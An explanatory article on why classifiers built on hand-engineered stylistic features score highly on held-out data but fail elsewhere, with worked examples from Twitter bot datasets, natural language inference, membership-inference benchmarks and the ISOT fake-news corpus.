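# Shortcut learning from dataset artefacts: why hand-engineered stylistic features fail to generalise

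## Classifiers, stylistic features and what it means to generalise

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Many classifiers for detecting fake news, deceptive statements, bot accounts and machine-written text use measurements of writing style, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and the amount of punctuation. They often label more than 95% of texts correctly when the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts, but far fewer when the test texts come from elsewhere. One explanation is that style in the training collection reflected how the texts were gathered (a dataset artefact), and that the classifier learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. Checking this explanation requires understanding how such a classifier works and what its score measures.

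### Turning a text into numbers

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, began with questions of authorship. One early success was Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's work on the twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Classifiers use the same kind of measurement as features, which are measurable properties of the input. A person chooses and defines hand-engineered features in advance, whereas a neural network forms learned features during training. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built a detector of machine-written text from a pool of 38 hand-engineered features, including four of the five features below.

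| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | V / N, where V is the number of different words and N the number of words in all |
| Sentence-length variation | √(Σ(ℓᵢ − m)² / S), where ℓᵢ is the length of sentence i in words, m the mean length and S the number of sentences |
| Punctuation count | number of punctuation marks |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words) |
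| Perplexity | P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N), where P is the probability that a language model gives to the text |

A short example text reads, "The mayor denied the report. Nobody at the city office believed the mayor, and the paper printed the story anyway!" It has 20 words, of which 14 are different ("the" occurs six times and "mayor" twice), so the type-token ratio is 14 / 20 = 0.70. The sentences have 5 and 15 words, each 5 away from the mean of 10, so the sentence-length variation is 5. The text also has three punctuation marks. The classifier receives only the list (0.70, 5, 3, …), which has no entry for what the mayor denied or whether the report was true.

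These measurements can also capture properties they were not meant to measure. Type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of machine-text detection in Russian, cites a comparison of vocabulary measures in which only one, MTLD, did not depend on length. A classifier that uses the plain ratio therefore gets some information about text length, even if its designer did not include length as a feature. The Flesch score, which *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports to describe its test texts, is higher for easier prose, and long sentences and long words both lower it.

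Perplexity measures how well a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, predicts a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The value depends on the model as well as the text. For example, *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives every colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, while a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Across three simple models tested on the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity fell from 962 to 170 to 109 as the models used more context.

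### From the numbers to a label

Logistic regression is the simplest common way to get from features to a label. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the probability is above 0.5, the classifier gives the positive label. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, another chapter of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review using six features: the number of positive words (3), the number of negative words (2), whether "no" appears (1), the number of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether an exclamation mark appears (0), and the logarithm of the length (4.19). With respective weights of 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and b = 0.1, z is 0.833 and the probability that the review is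 favourable is 0.70. The exclamation mark and the length are stylistic features. Changing one full stop in the review to an exclamation mark raises z by 2.0 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.94, although the reviewer's opinion of the film has not changed.

Training sets the weights. In the usual procedure, gradient descent, they start at zero, and the program goes through labelled examples, changing each weight by

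learning rate × (true label − predicted probability) × feature value

where the learning rate is a small constant. Jurafsky and Martin take one such step on a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. The predicted probability is 0.5, because all the weights are zero. At a learning rate of 0.1 the weight for positive words moves to 0.15 and the weight for negative words to 0.10. The second weight has moved the wrong way: negative words now count in a film's favour, because they happened to occur in a favourable review. Unfavourable reviews full of negative words would normally correct this. If the collection had none, nothing in the formula would.

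A decision tree assigns a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether sentence-length variation is below 8 and the next, for texts where it is, whether the type-token ratio is above 0.6. To build the tree, the training program tries many cut-off points on every feature, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the search within each resulting group. A random forest combines many trees, which differ because each is built from a different random sample. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) includes a detector of this kind, which reduces each document to five numbers and passes them to a forest of 200 trees. Three of the numbers are type-token ratio, perplexity and the variance of sentence lengths (which the paper calls burstiness, though other papers use that term for other quantities). The other two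 measure how far the text's use of common function words departs from a human reference, and how deeply its grammar nests.

Both methods look for features that go with the label. Neither has any information about why they do.

### The held-out test

A classifier that had memorised its training examples would label them all correctly, so a high score on those examples is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Experimenters therefore usually shuffle the collection, train on most of it and test on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts and run the experiment ten times, testing on a different part each time and training on the other nine, then average the ten scores.

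This procedure assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, p(x, y), over features x and labels y. A random split ensures this, so the held-out score is a fair estimate of how the classifier would perform on further draws from that distribution. "Generalise" can mean performing well on unseen examples from the same collection, which an in-distribution test measures, or on examples from another source, topic, period or generator, which only an out-of-distribution test can measure.

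Generalising across splits of one dataset is easily confused with generalising to texts from other sources. Pudasaini and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on a benchmark of essays, news and fiction. Scores for all their classifiers varied by no more than about half a percentage point from fold to fold, which they describe as robust generalisation across data splits. That description is accurate, but all ten folds came from one collection, so the small spread doesn't show how the classifiers would perform on texts from any other, a limit the paper also stresses. Jurafsky and Martin give the older rule of thumb that the test set should reflect the language on which people will use the model, so a system for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures.

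### What the scores measure

Pudasaini and colleagues' best classifier on this benchmark is a support vector machine, another method of drawing a boundary between two classes. The following counts come from applying its reported error rates on held-out data to the benchmark's 3,589 validation texts.

| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,312 machine-written texts | 2,265 | 47 |
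| 1,277 human-written texts | 77 | 1,200 |

- Accuracy is the share of all texts with the right label: (2,265 + 1,200) / 3,589 = 96.5%.
- Precision is the share of "machine" labels that are right: 2,265 / 2,342 = 96.7%.
- Recall is the share of machine-written texts that the classifier catches: 2,265 / 2,312 = 98.0%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 97.3%. It stays low if either of them is low.
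- The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the classifier wrongly flags: 77 / 1,277 = 6.0%.

All five measures depend on the cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The support vector machine had an AUC of 0.994 in cross-validation.

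Machine-written texts make up 64% of this test set, so a program that always answered "machine" would have an F1 of 78%. An F1 in the seventies can look like partial success, but it may be no better than this baseline.

These measures also depend on how common the positive class is. Suppose a university runs the same detector, with the same error rates, on 10,000 essays of which 100 are machine-written. It catches 98 of the 100, but it also flags 6.0% of the other 9,900, which is 597 students who wrote their own work. Precision falls from 97% to 14%, while accuracy barely changes, at 94%. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which 100 of a million tweets are about a certain brand of pie. A classifier that finds none of them is 99.99% accurate.

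### When the data change

In the university example only the proportion of the two classes changed. That is one kind of distribution shift, the general name for a difference between the data behind a classifier's training and the data that it meets later. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, sorts the main kinds in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*:

- In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same.
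- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x), the probability of a label given the features, stays the same. A classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then has to deal with cartoons.
- In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different label. The names of soft drinks in different parts of the United States are the chapter's example.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the data consist of several groups whose proportions change. Some assumption about how the data can change is unavoidable, because no classifier could prepare for labels that might flip while the inputs stayed the same.

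*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) offers a scheme that fits stylistic features better. It describes every example by a set of attributes, one of which is the label. Under its "spurious correlation" shift, an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in the test data. Under "low-data drift", some values of an attribute are scarce in training, and under "unseen data shift" they are missing. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates spurious correlation with training data in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A classifier trained to name the shape can get every training example right by using only the colour, but it would then be right only a third of the time on a test set where all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common. In a collection of texts, provenance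 (the publisher, platform, author group or generating model behind each text) can be correlated with the label in the same way.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a real start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men seldom give blood samples, so the company took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking. It would have been useless in a clinic, where most patients are older men whether or not they have the disease. The chapter classifies this as extreme covariate shift, on the view that the relationship between a full description of a patient and the disease never changed. For a classifier with only a few measurements, though, p(y | x) does change.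 Hormone levels typical of an older man predicted disease in the training data but are very weak evidence of it in the clinic. Hand-engineered stylistic features are also a small set of measurements, so their relationship to the label can change in the same way.

### The argument in five premises

The case against stylistic features is that something similar happened with texts. It rests on five factual claims, each tested in the sections that follow.

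1. Collection ties style to the label. If the texts in one class come from other publishers, writers or periods than the texts in the other, their style will differ for that reason alone.
2. The held-out test repeats the same quirk and so hides it. When a classifier fits accidents of a few training examples, which is ordinary overfitting, its held-out score drops. A quirk that runs through the whole collection raises the score on both sides of the split.
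3. Practitioners pick features because they separate the classes in the data at hand. Jurafsky and Martin describe hand design as a matter of examining the training set with linguistic intuitions in mind. Pudasaini and colleagues cut their 38 features to 30 for each benchmark by keeping the subset with the best F1 in cross-validation on that benchmark. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studies that selected features within one type of text reported high quality on that type and did not test whether the features transferred.
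4. Training gives weight to whatever predicts the label, for whatever reason. A feature that happens to occur in only one class gets a very high weight, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.
5. New data break the link between the style and the label. The argument can fail here even if the other four premises hold. If machine-written sentences really are more uniform in length wherever they turn up, the feature will go on working, and the classifier deserved its high score.

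## How collecting a dataset ties style to the label

The first premise is that the classes in a dataset can differ in style merely because of how someone collected the data. Evidence comes from Twitter accounts, photographs, sentence pairs and the training data of language models. In several of these cases, the collection procedure is documented well enough to trace a cue to its cause.

### What counts as an artefact

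A dataset artefact is a regularity that links inputs to labels because of how people collected, labelled or formatted one dataset. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish the distribution of examples in the world, P_gt, from the distorted distribution P that a dataset samples. In one example, photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature and photographs of landbirds do not, so the signature predicts the label even though it has nothing to do with birds.

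For a yes-or-no feature f and two classes, this notation allows a simple measure of an artefact's size:

artefact = [P(f | class 1) − P(f | class 2)] − [P_gt(f | class 1) − P_gt(f | class 2)]

The first bracket is the gap between the classes in the dataset, and the second is the same gap in the world. A feature can therefore have a real link to the label even when part of its gap in the dataset is an artefact.

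Artefacts differ from label noise, which means that some labels are wrong. A dataset can have a strong artefact even if every label is correct. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, stress that artefacts make no single example incorrect, because the fault is in the mix of examples.

Leakage occurs when a classifier is trained on information it won't have in use. For example, if a random split puts X-rays of one patient in both the training and test sets, a network can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Splitting by patient prevents this, but no similar split would remove the photographer's signature, because every new waterbird picture from the same collection also has one.

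Collecting more data reduces sampling error, which is the chance difference between the classes, but does not reduce an artefact. The larger dataset makes the artefact easier to learn.

### Twitter bots: different sources and rule-of-thumb labels

Studies of elections and false news often begin by removing automated accounts, and researchers outside the platforms depend on public datasets to train classifiers for this. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested eleven of these datasets using decision trees with a maximum depth of four. Each tree could use only the kinds of feature that the best published system used. They reported a shallower tree when it did nearly as well as a deeper one.

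The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which they trained a random forest on all but one of the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a classifier labels correctly, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, whatever the proportion of bots to humans.

| Dataset | Questions in a row | Tree's accuracy | Points behind best published | Balanced accuracy, training datasets | Balanced accuracy, left-out dataset |
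|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 5 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 80% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 22 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 92% | 3 | – | – |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 80% | – | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 9 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
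| yang-2013 | 4 | 96% | 3 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

On seven of the ten datasets with a published score, the tree came within five points of the best system. On cresci-2017, a single question came within two points of a deep neural network. But some of the figures make the trees look better than they are. Yang-2013 has ten humans for every bot, so answering "human" every time would be 91% accurate, and the tree's F1 there is 19 points below the best.

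The questions themselves point to the collection procedures:

- On cresci-2017, one good question is whether the account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, while the bots were spammers and fake followers from elsewhere.
- On caverlee-2011, the date of the account's creation matters. The researchers lured spam accounts with decoys for about eight months from December 2009. Spam accounts probably don't last long, and very few of those in the dataset were more than a month old when collection began.
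- On twibot-2020, the only question is whether the user is verified, meaning that the account has Twitter's badge of confirmed identity. The collectors started from well-known verified users and worked outwards through their networks, which probably brought in many more verified users. They then labelled every verified account human by rule. Crowd workers labelled the rest, and the collectors dropped accounts on which the workers disagreed too much.

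The trees' worst result, on rtbust-2019, may have a similar explanation. The dataset's creators picked out bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets, and the best published system used that timing. Hays and colleagues lacked the timing data and suspect that a simple rule would have done much better with it.

Simple rules for detecting bots mostly fail to carry over from one dataset to another, although they should if they worked because bots are easy to spot. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on each dataset and tested them on each of the others, using the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships, which nearly all the datasets include. For most pairs of datasets, the results were no better than guessing, and for some they were worse, which can happen when bots are more active than humans in one dataset and less active in the other. Training on all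 the datasets but one helped little, with balanced accuracy on the left-out dataset between 0.52 and 0.62 in seven cases out of ten. The other three datasets shared accounts with the training data or had been collected and labelled in similar ways.

The four counts in this second experiment do not include the badge or the word "earthquake", so the experiment doesn't test those cues directly. The datasets also cover different kinds of bot, so a classifier that has seen only spammers may fail on fake followers even if it hasn't learned a shortcut.

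To deal with the second problem, Hays and colleagues trained decision trees to tell which dataset an account came from, comparing only accounts of the same kind. One question separated two sets of purchased fake followers with 97% accuracy. Among seven sets of spammers, balanced accuracy was 0.75, where guessing would give less than 0.15. Differences between kinds of bot cannot explain the result for human accounts, where balanced accuracy was 0.43 across six datasets, against 0.17 for guessing.

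### Naming the dataset

The task of guessing which dataset an example came from is older than the work on bots. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced it for photographs in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, recount that a classifier using hand-engineered features could tell the image datasets of the time apart with high accuracy. Torralba and Efros also found that a model trained on one dataset to recognise objects such as cars often did poorly on another.

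Liu and He repeated the game with much larger collections that were meant to be diverse. They trained a neural network on one million images from each of three collections, then tested whether it could identify which collection each new image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, the network's accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three.

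To control for sampling error, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection and set the network the same task. It could memorise a small enough set of training images, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. With three real collections, by contrast, training on more images raised accuracy on new ones. The network was therefore learning patterns shared by the images within each collection.

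It is less clear what the classifier learned. It did not rely mainly on compression marks and similar traces, since accuracy was still 68.4% after Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds and product shots in one collection and scenery in another, but Liu and He conclude that the form of the bias remains largely unknown.

The dataset-naming experiment matters because people often build a labelled collection by taking each class from a different source. In the ISOT fake-news corpus, for example, all the real articles come from one news agency. A classifier that can identify an item's source in such a collection can also predict its label.

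### Writing to order

Writing style can still reveal the label when the same people write both classes, if they know the label while they write. In the Story Cloze task, a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending from two, both written by crowd workers. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, report that Schwartz and colleagues got the best score of the time in 2017 with a linear classifier that used stylistic features of the endings and never saw the story. Other researchers found that sentence length, sentiment and negation were enough for high accuracy.

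The best-known case is natural language inference, the task of classifying how a hypothesis sentence relates to a premise sentence. The three labels are entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (it could be either). For the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI used the same method but took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

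A classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always predicting the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier using single words and pairs of words as features.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only neural network on SNLI, where it got 69.0%, and on nine other datasets. In five of the nine, a program had assembled the sentence pairs and people had only labelled them. The model gained nothing on three of these five and about five to seven points on the other two, compared with 35 points on SNLI. Asking people to write hypotheses for a given label therefore seems to be a major cause of the tie between style and label, though not the only one. In a dataset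 that programs had converted from a paraphrase collection, many of the non-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical ("That is the way the system creations"), and the model appeared to use this.

The telltale words suggest how workers wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, and since many captions were about dogs, they wrote about cats instead. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added details ("tall", "sad", "first") or a reason ("because").

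Length also helped predict the label. Half of SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. The instructions may partly explain this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field".

To see whether full classifiers also benefited, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Since 72.7% is far above chance, the system had learned something about how the two sentences relate, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much. Fact-checking data have a similar weakness. According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence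 Insufficiency* (2026), Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers could perform competitively on the FEVER dataset by reading the claim without the evidence.

Later dataset builders tried several remedies. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared the usual procedure with four new ones. Asking annotators to edit a copy of the premise, instead of writing in an empty box, largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. However, models trained on the new data did no better on other language tasks than those trained on data from the old procedure. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) found that pairing sentences automatically and having people only label them produced worse training data than having people write the sentences.

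Expert writers may leave fewer stylistic clues to the label. In the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), a hypothesis-only model scored about 60% on test examples by lay writers and up to 14% lower on examples by experts. The model was trained only on lay writing, though, so the experts may have had stylistic habits that it could not have learned.

Using language models to write the hypotheses tied style to the label more closely than using crowd workers had. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 86% to 96% on the models' versions, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88%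 on GPT-4's, higher than on new human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses shared some of the same patterns and followed them more consistently.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to build *SEA-NLI*, a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, but they set strict rules. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not rest on simple negation, and neutral hypotheses could not contain hedges such as "might". The researchers then discarded or regenerated every example that either a simple word-based classifier or a strong inference model labelled correctly. Only 492 of 23,712 candidates passed the first round.

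Gururangan and colleagues had warned that filters of this kind can create new artefacts. If a dataset builder deletes all the contradictions containing "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. They suggested balancing such cues across the labels instead.

### Dates and file formats

Artefacts can also appear when nobody writes anything for the dataset and both classes come from the same website. Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data, for instance to detect the use of copyrighted books. Since few developers publish a random held-out part of their training data, researchers usually build test sets afterwards. They take members from sources the developer probably used and look for similar non-members, which are often newer.

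Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two groups in eight such benchmarks without querying any model. Their "blind" rules used dates, single words or short strings of characters. In the table, members are the positive class, "recall at 5%" means recall at a false positive rate of 5%, and AUC is a percentage.

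| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, before 2017 or after 2022 | recall at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Books, with non-members from 2023 on | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Wikipedia, earlier or later | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Preprints, earlier or later | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Preprints, all earlier ones or one month | recall at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Preprints, two successive months | recall at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
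| Image captions | recall at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg books | recall at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

For the Wikipedia events, checking only whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later gave a recall of 52.3%, higher than the best attack's.

The Gutenberg benchmark shows how hard it is to match two groups after the fact. Its builders kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910 to limit differences in date. But the members were added to the online library before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards, and at some point the library changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Small differences like this gave the blind rule most of its advantage. On the text of the books alone, its recall was 16.6%, slightly below the best attack but still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

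In the captions benchmark, the non-members were machine translations into English. The translation program could not produce certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so none of the non-members contained them.

Several of the margins are tiny, and one depends on how the data is split. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's books on the same side of the split, the blind rule's AUC on the books benchmark fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, below the best attack. The comparison still means that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that an attack has extracted anything from a model, though it does not prove that the attacks relied on dates or formats. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training, so that members and non-members differ only by chance.

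### When the cue is partly real

One objection is that some of these cues reflect real differences. Bots probably are verified less often than people, so a classifier that uses the badge has learned something true about Twitter. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds, for example, do appear against water more often than landbirds. Poliak and colleagues make a similar allowance for one of their datasets, where a hypothesis-only model could correctly classify "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false by using knowledge about experts and campaigns rather than a quirk of the data.

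The published figures can be used to estimate how much of the verified-badge cue is real. The collectors of twibot-2020 labelled every verified account human, so the rule "unverified means bot" catches every bot. The rule's balanced accuracy of 0.80 is the average of the shares of bots and humans it classifies correctly. The share for bots is 100%, so the share for humans must be about 60%. Since the rule classifies only verified accounts as human, about 60% of the human accounts in the dataset are verified.

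The objection is right about the direction of the cue, but the classifier's score depends on the size of the gap between the classes. Suppose that on Twitter as a whole the figure is 1% for humans and zero for bots. The gap is then 60 points in the dataset but one point on Twitter, and the artefact accounts for the other 59. The same rule would label 99 of every 100 people on Twitter as bots.

One way to tell a real cue from a collection quirk is to compare the same class across datasets. If human accounts from two datasets differ on a feature as much as humans and bots do, the feature probably reflects how the accounts were collected. Another way is to gather both classes by one procedure, such as a random sample of accounts from the same month, and see whether the difference remains. The labels must also come from something other than the cue. If a rule labels every verified account in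 twibot-2020 as human, adding more data labelled that way cannot reveal a verified bot.

A cue that keeps working across datasets collected by different people with different methods probably reflects a real difference between the classes. Failure on a new dataset is weaker evidence that the cue was an artefact, because a real cue can also stop working over time, for instance when bot makers learn to avoid it.

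## Fake-news detection: publisher style mistaken for falsehood

In the ISOT corpus, one of the most widely used collections for fake-news detection, every real article comes from Reuters and every fake one from an outlet that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. Verma (2026) audited the corpus in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, testing classifiers on the usual held-out articles, then on new topics, and then on a different corpus. The audit tests the second premise, that a held-out test cannot reveal a quirk that runs through the whole collection.

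### Why the corpus cannot separate style from truth

Verma describes each article as a pair, d = (s, c). The provenance signature s is the publisher's habits of style, formatting and editing, and the content c is whatever bears on whether the article is true. A fake-news detector is supposed to use c, but the corpus contains only two of the four possible combinations of s and c.

| | Real | Fake |
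|---|---|---|
| From Reuters | 21,417 | 0 |
| From a flagged outlet | 0 | 23,481 |

Suppose one classifier recognises Reuters style perfectly and another checks facts perfectly. They give the same answer for every article in the table, so they have the same accuracy, F1 and AUC on any split of the corpus. Training on the corpus therefore does not favour the fact-checker, and testing on it cannot show which rule a model has learned. Distinguishing the two rules would require articles that belong in the empty cells, either false stories in Reuters style or true stories from flagged outlets.

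Verma expresses this using mutual information, I(s; y), which measures how much knowing the style s reduces uncertainty about the label y. With two classes of similar size, the maximum is about one bit. The mutual information is close to that maximum in ISOT and would be far lower for news in general.

The labels may even give the style rule an advantage over fact-checking, because flagged outlets also publish accurate articles. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) describes a corpus in which BuzzFeed journalists checked 801 articles from six hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) publishers and rated 458 of them mostly true. If ISOT's flagged outlets are similar, a perfect fact-checker would score lower on ISOT than a classifier that only recognises Reuters.

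### Removing the obvious leaks

Verma used a simple classifier as a probe, a logistic regression on TF-IDF values. Each article has one value for every word or pair of adjacent words, and the value is high when the term is frequent in the article but rare in the rest of the corpus. Before computing these values, the program removes capitalisation, punctuation, digits and very common words such as "the". The features are based on word counts, unlike the sentence lengths and readability scores discussed earlier, although word choice is also part of style.

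| What the classifier used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Headline and text | 0.9935 |
| The same, without duplicate articles | 0.9865 |
| The same, without the name "Reuters" | 0.9886 |
| Without either (the cleaned corpus) | 0.9814 |
| Cleaned corpus, trained on only 543 articles | 0.9334 |
| Cleaned corpus, headlines only | 0.9265 |
| Cleaned corpus, without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.9263 |

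The subject field is a label that comes with each article in the data file. Real articles have one of two values and fake articles one of six others, so a classifier can classify every article correctly from this field alone. The score of 0.9935 already excludes it. The other two leaks are the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and duplication, since 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set unless duplicates are removed. Removing both leaks lowers the score by only 1.2 points, to 0.9814.

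The remaining evidence is spread over many words. The strongest evidence for "real" includes "said", weekday names and "factbox", which are typical of newswire copy. The strongest evidence for "fake" includes "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which are typical of web publishing. Verma describes the shortcut as a register rather than a token. That is mostly right, but the top twenty words also include "obama", "hillary" and "gop", so topic differences also contribute.

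### New topics from the same newswire

For a harder test, Verma trained classifiers on Reuters political news and fake articles under three subject labels, then tested them on Reuters world news and fake articles under the other three. The figures below are for the linear classifier with the best validation score.

| Measure | Random split | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the usual cut-off | 0.9905 | 0.8067 |
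| F1 at the best possible cut-off | 0.9918 | 0.8887 |
| F1 with the original share of fake articles | 0.9905 | 0.9427 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 |

The fall in the first row combines several effects. Only 11.9% of the new test articles are fake, against 46.1% in the random split, which lowers precision. The old cut-off may also be wrong for the new articles. Verma estimated the effect of class balance by randomly dropping real articles until 46.1% of the test set was fake, which brought F1 back up to 0.94.

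Verma measures the loss of discrimination, meaning a poorer ability to rank fake articles above real ones, by average precision. This averages the precision at every cut-off where the classifier catches one more fake article, so it doesn't depend on any single cut-off. Contrary to what Verma assumes, it does depend on class balance. A random ranking would score about 0.12 here and 0.46 on the random split. AUC depends on neither a single cut-off nor class balance, and it also shows a real loss. Its fall is small in absolute terms, but the chance of ranking a random real article as more suspicious than a random fake one rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 78.

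On the new topics, F1 fell to 0.81 because the error rates and the class balance both changed. The classifier wrongly flagged 5.5% of real articles, up from 0.6% on the random split, and real articles outnumbered fake ones by seven to one. The change in class balance alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.97, and the change in error rates alone would have lowered it to 0.94. The combined drop is larger because false alarms reduce F1 more when real articles greatly outnumber fake ones.

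This test is still too easy because the real articles all come from Reuters. A classifier that recognises Reuters style can keep relying on that style, which may be why the ranking held up so well. The test also changes several things at once, since the subject labels partly reflect an article's site or section. The data file doesn't name the publishers of the fake articles, so Verma could not make a source-disjoint split.

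Splitting the corpus by date hardly affected the scores, probably because publishers' habits changed little between 2016 and 2017. The classifier had an average precision of 0.9964 when trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones.

### A neural network on the same articles

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained neural network with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits. On the random split it beat the linear classifier, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the new topics its F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for labelling every article fake. It caught nearly every fake article but also flagged 77% of the real ones.

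Much of this fall came from a bad cut-off, since the best cut-off would have given 0.80. But average precision was also lower than the linear classifier's (0.87 against 0.95), and this was true in all five runs with different random seeds.

Just before this failure, DistilBERT had a validation F1 of 0.9995. Developers hold back part of the data as a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of a model. Verma drew this set from the training topics, as a developer without labelled examples of the new topics would have to. Its articles had the same quirks as the training articles, so the validation score did not reveal the problem.

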